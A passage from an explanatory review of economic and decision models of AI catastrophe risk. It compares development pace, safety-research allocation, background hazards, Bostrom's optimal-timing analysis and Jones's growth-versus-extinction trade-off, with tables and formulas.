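| 5% | 0.051 | 2.6% | 0.026 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 13.8% | 0.148 |
| 75% | 1.386 | 51.0% | 0.714 |
| 90% | 2.303 | 69.4% | 1.185 |

The early work cuts cumulative hazard by just under half in every row. Halving the hazard replaces the survival probability with its square root, so a 25% chance of survival becomes almost 50%, and a 75% chance becomes about 86%. Someone who thinks the 75% judgement is far too high can therefore still accept the proportional cut in hazard, if they accept the assumptions about safety research.

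The results depend heavily on those assumptions. If safety research were a quarter as productive, with h and k unchanged, the full-speed risk would be 98%, and a constant safety share of about 15% would lower it only to 97%.

The scenario also counts danger only until AI reaches the top capability level. If state risk at that level continued afterwards, declining only as knowledge grew, the chance of catastrophe would be 99.98% at full speed and 99.25% with the constant 15% share. Even if the continuing risk were a quarter as high, the chances would be 96% and 85%. Much of the reported safety therefore depends on assuming that a successful takeoff ends the danger from AI.

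These models leave out pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes, but this hardly affects the estimated risk during the takeoff itself. Ord's estimates imply a hazard from everything except AI of about 0.077% a year, or about 0.1% over 18 months.

### Slowing down in order to learn

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also compares two sources of computing power for more safety work: customers and capability research. Taking it from capability research slows progress, but each unit of safety work then removes 25% more hazard than if the power came from customers, because the extra time for learning outweighs the extra exposure. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, taking the power from customers would remove more hazard.

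Within the 11.5% limit on lost services, however, if a lab already takes computing power from customers, also slowing capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one more percentage point. Starting safety work early matters much more under that limit. Larger delays can reduce the risk further. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a lab that first uses all its computing power for safety and then develops AI along the original path. In the model, computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can keep to the full-speed research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. One version of this plan reduces the risk to 8% even if safety research is only as productive as the plan requires, but customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years.

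Adding knowledge to the 18-month example reverses the earlier result. Let each later hazard fall at Gan's rate of about 0.086 a month. The cumulative hazard over T months is then the initial monthly hazard multiplied by

[1 − exp(−0.086T)]/0.086.

Halving the pace lowers the initial hazard from 0.02 to 0.015 a month, raises T from 18 to 36 and lowers the total from 0.183 to 0.166.

| Assumptions | Half pace | Full pace | Double pace |
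|---|---|---|---|
| No learning, speed does not affect each step's risk | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Learning, speed does not affect each step's risk | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.188 |
| No learning, doubling speed doubles each step's risk | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Learning, doubling speed doubles each step's risk | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.313 |

If speed does not affect each step's risk, halving the pace is safer only if knowledge reduces the hazard at a rate above 0.061 a month. Gan's rate is not far above this. If the AI Futures Project had estimated a 50% risk under its safety regime instead of 40%, Gan's method would give a rate of 0.060, and half pace would be very slightly more dangerous than full pace.

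The slower pace might also expose humanity to other dangers for longer. If reaching the endpoint would end all background risk, for example because a safe superintelligence could prevent wars and pandemics, halving the pace would prolong that risk by 18 months. The slower pace lowers the AI hazard by 0.0166, so a background hazard above about 1.1% a year (0.0166/1.5) would outweigh the gain. This threshold is 14 times the 0.077% a year implied by Ord's estimates. If AI removed only half the background risk, the threshold would be 2.2%.

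Background risk is a reason to develop AI faster only to the extent that AI would reduce that risk. If a finished AI would leave the other dangers unchanged, humanity would face the same background hazard each year whether it developed AI quickly or slowly.

At a background hazard of 0.077% a year, the total risk in this example would be lowest if development ran at about a tenth of full pace and took 15 years. That assumes researchers could keep learning at the same rate without stronger systems to study and that no rival would overtake them. Gan's papers instead allow a delay of only 12 months, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. For a lab or country that cares about humanity's survival, a less careful rival is probably a stronger reason to hurry than the background risk of extinction.

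### Waiting while people die

For people alive today, the background hazard of ordinary death is much higher. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of existing people, leaving out the future generations who account for most of the value in the earlier models.

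He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 years if their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x can be as high as 97%. This compares launching now with never launching, and the result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. With the full 1,400 years but a discount rate of 3% a year, it would be about 44%.

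Waiting for a safer launch is usually better than never launching. In a simple model that Damon Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom notes, people should wait as long as safety work raises the chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion each year than the background hazard reduces it. In Bostrom's case, the background hazard is a death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, a year.

The table applies Bostrom's life expectancies to a launch risk that falls by a fixed percentage each year. It shows the wait that would maximise the life expectancy of people alive today.

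| Launch risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom finds the same pattern. Most of the optimal delays he calculates are under ten years, and the longest occur when safety progress is intermediate to slow. When progress is very fast, a short delay is enough to get most of the benefit, and when it is very slow, waiting improves safety too little to be worthwhile.

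The best time to wait before launching superintelligence depends heavily on whose deaths count as the background hazard. With a launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait for existing people is eight months. It is 31 years for someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival and expects superintelligence to end the 0.077% background hazard. Bostrom recognises this difference and cites his 2003 work, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay reduces existential risk.

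Existing people would also disagree with one another. In the same case, someone with 60 years left to live would want to wait about four years, while someone with ten years left would want to launch immediately, even at a risk of 48%. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay further. Discounting usually lengthens it, because most of the extra years of life lie far in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years.

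In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing AI capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His calculations give people alive today a serious reason not to wait indefinitely, but only if AI would greatly extend their lives. They are little help in judging what is best for humanity over the long term.

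### How many years of risky growth are worth having?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks instead how long society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, Jones's main finding is that the answer depends strongly on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer.

Suppose, for example, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, growth stops when society stops using it, and each year of use adds a 1% extinction hazard. One more year of AI brings 10% more consumption in every later year, but also a 1% chance of losing all those years. Society should therefore continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that a year of life in the United States in 2019 was worth about five times a year's consumption.

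| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Cumulative risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 148-fold | 39% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.8-fold | 6% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.4-fold | 3% |

When relative risk aversion is 1, doubling consumption is equally valuable to rich and poor people, so society should keep using the AI for decades despite the risk. When it is 2 or 3, people soon have enough to lose that further growth isn't worth the risk. If the hazard were 2% a year instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all, whichever of the three values is right.

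A constant background hazard that AI does not affect makes no difference to these stopping times, because it shortens the future in which people would enjoy the extra consumption and the future they would lose to extinction by the same proportion. Discounting cancels out in the same way. The background hazard matters when AI changes it. Bostrom reports that Jones finds a much higher acceptable risk if AI also lowers death rates. In Bostrom's calculation, halving people's death rate would double their remaining life from 40 years to 80. For people who care only about their own lifespan, that alone would justify a one-off risk of up to 50%.

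Although Jones expresses the risk per year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner classify it as step risk, because each year of AI use also brings a fixed proportional advance. If society used AI half as intensively, it would take twice as long to reach the same level of consumption, with the same total risk. The total risk therefore depends on the level of consumption at which society stops, not on how fast it gets there.

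In the abstract of their newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. This example also assumes that the AI stops being dangerous as soon as growth stops. If the systems already built remained dangerous, so that stopping removed only half of the 1% hazard, a society with a relative risk aversion of 2 should continue for about 12 years instead of six.
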